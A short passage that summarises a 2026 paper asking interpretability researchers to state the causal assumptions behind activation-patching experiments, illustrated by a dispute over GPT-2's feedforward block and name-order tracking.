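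*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their conclusions. In activation patching, researchers assume, among other things, that the chosen components account for all the causal pathways, that the intervention does not activate a dormant circuit, and that the score measures the property of interest. The dispute over GPT-2's feedforward block concerned the last two. Without those assumptions, the experiment shows that replacing activations along one direction weakens the model's preference for the correct name, but not that the model normally uses that direction to track the order of the names.
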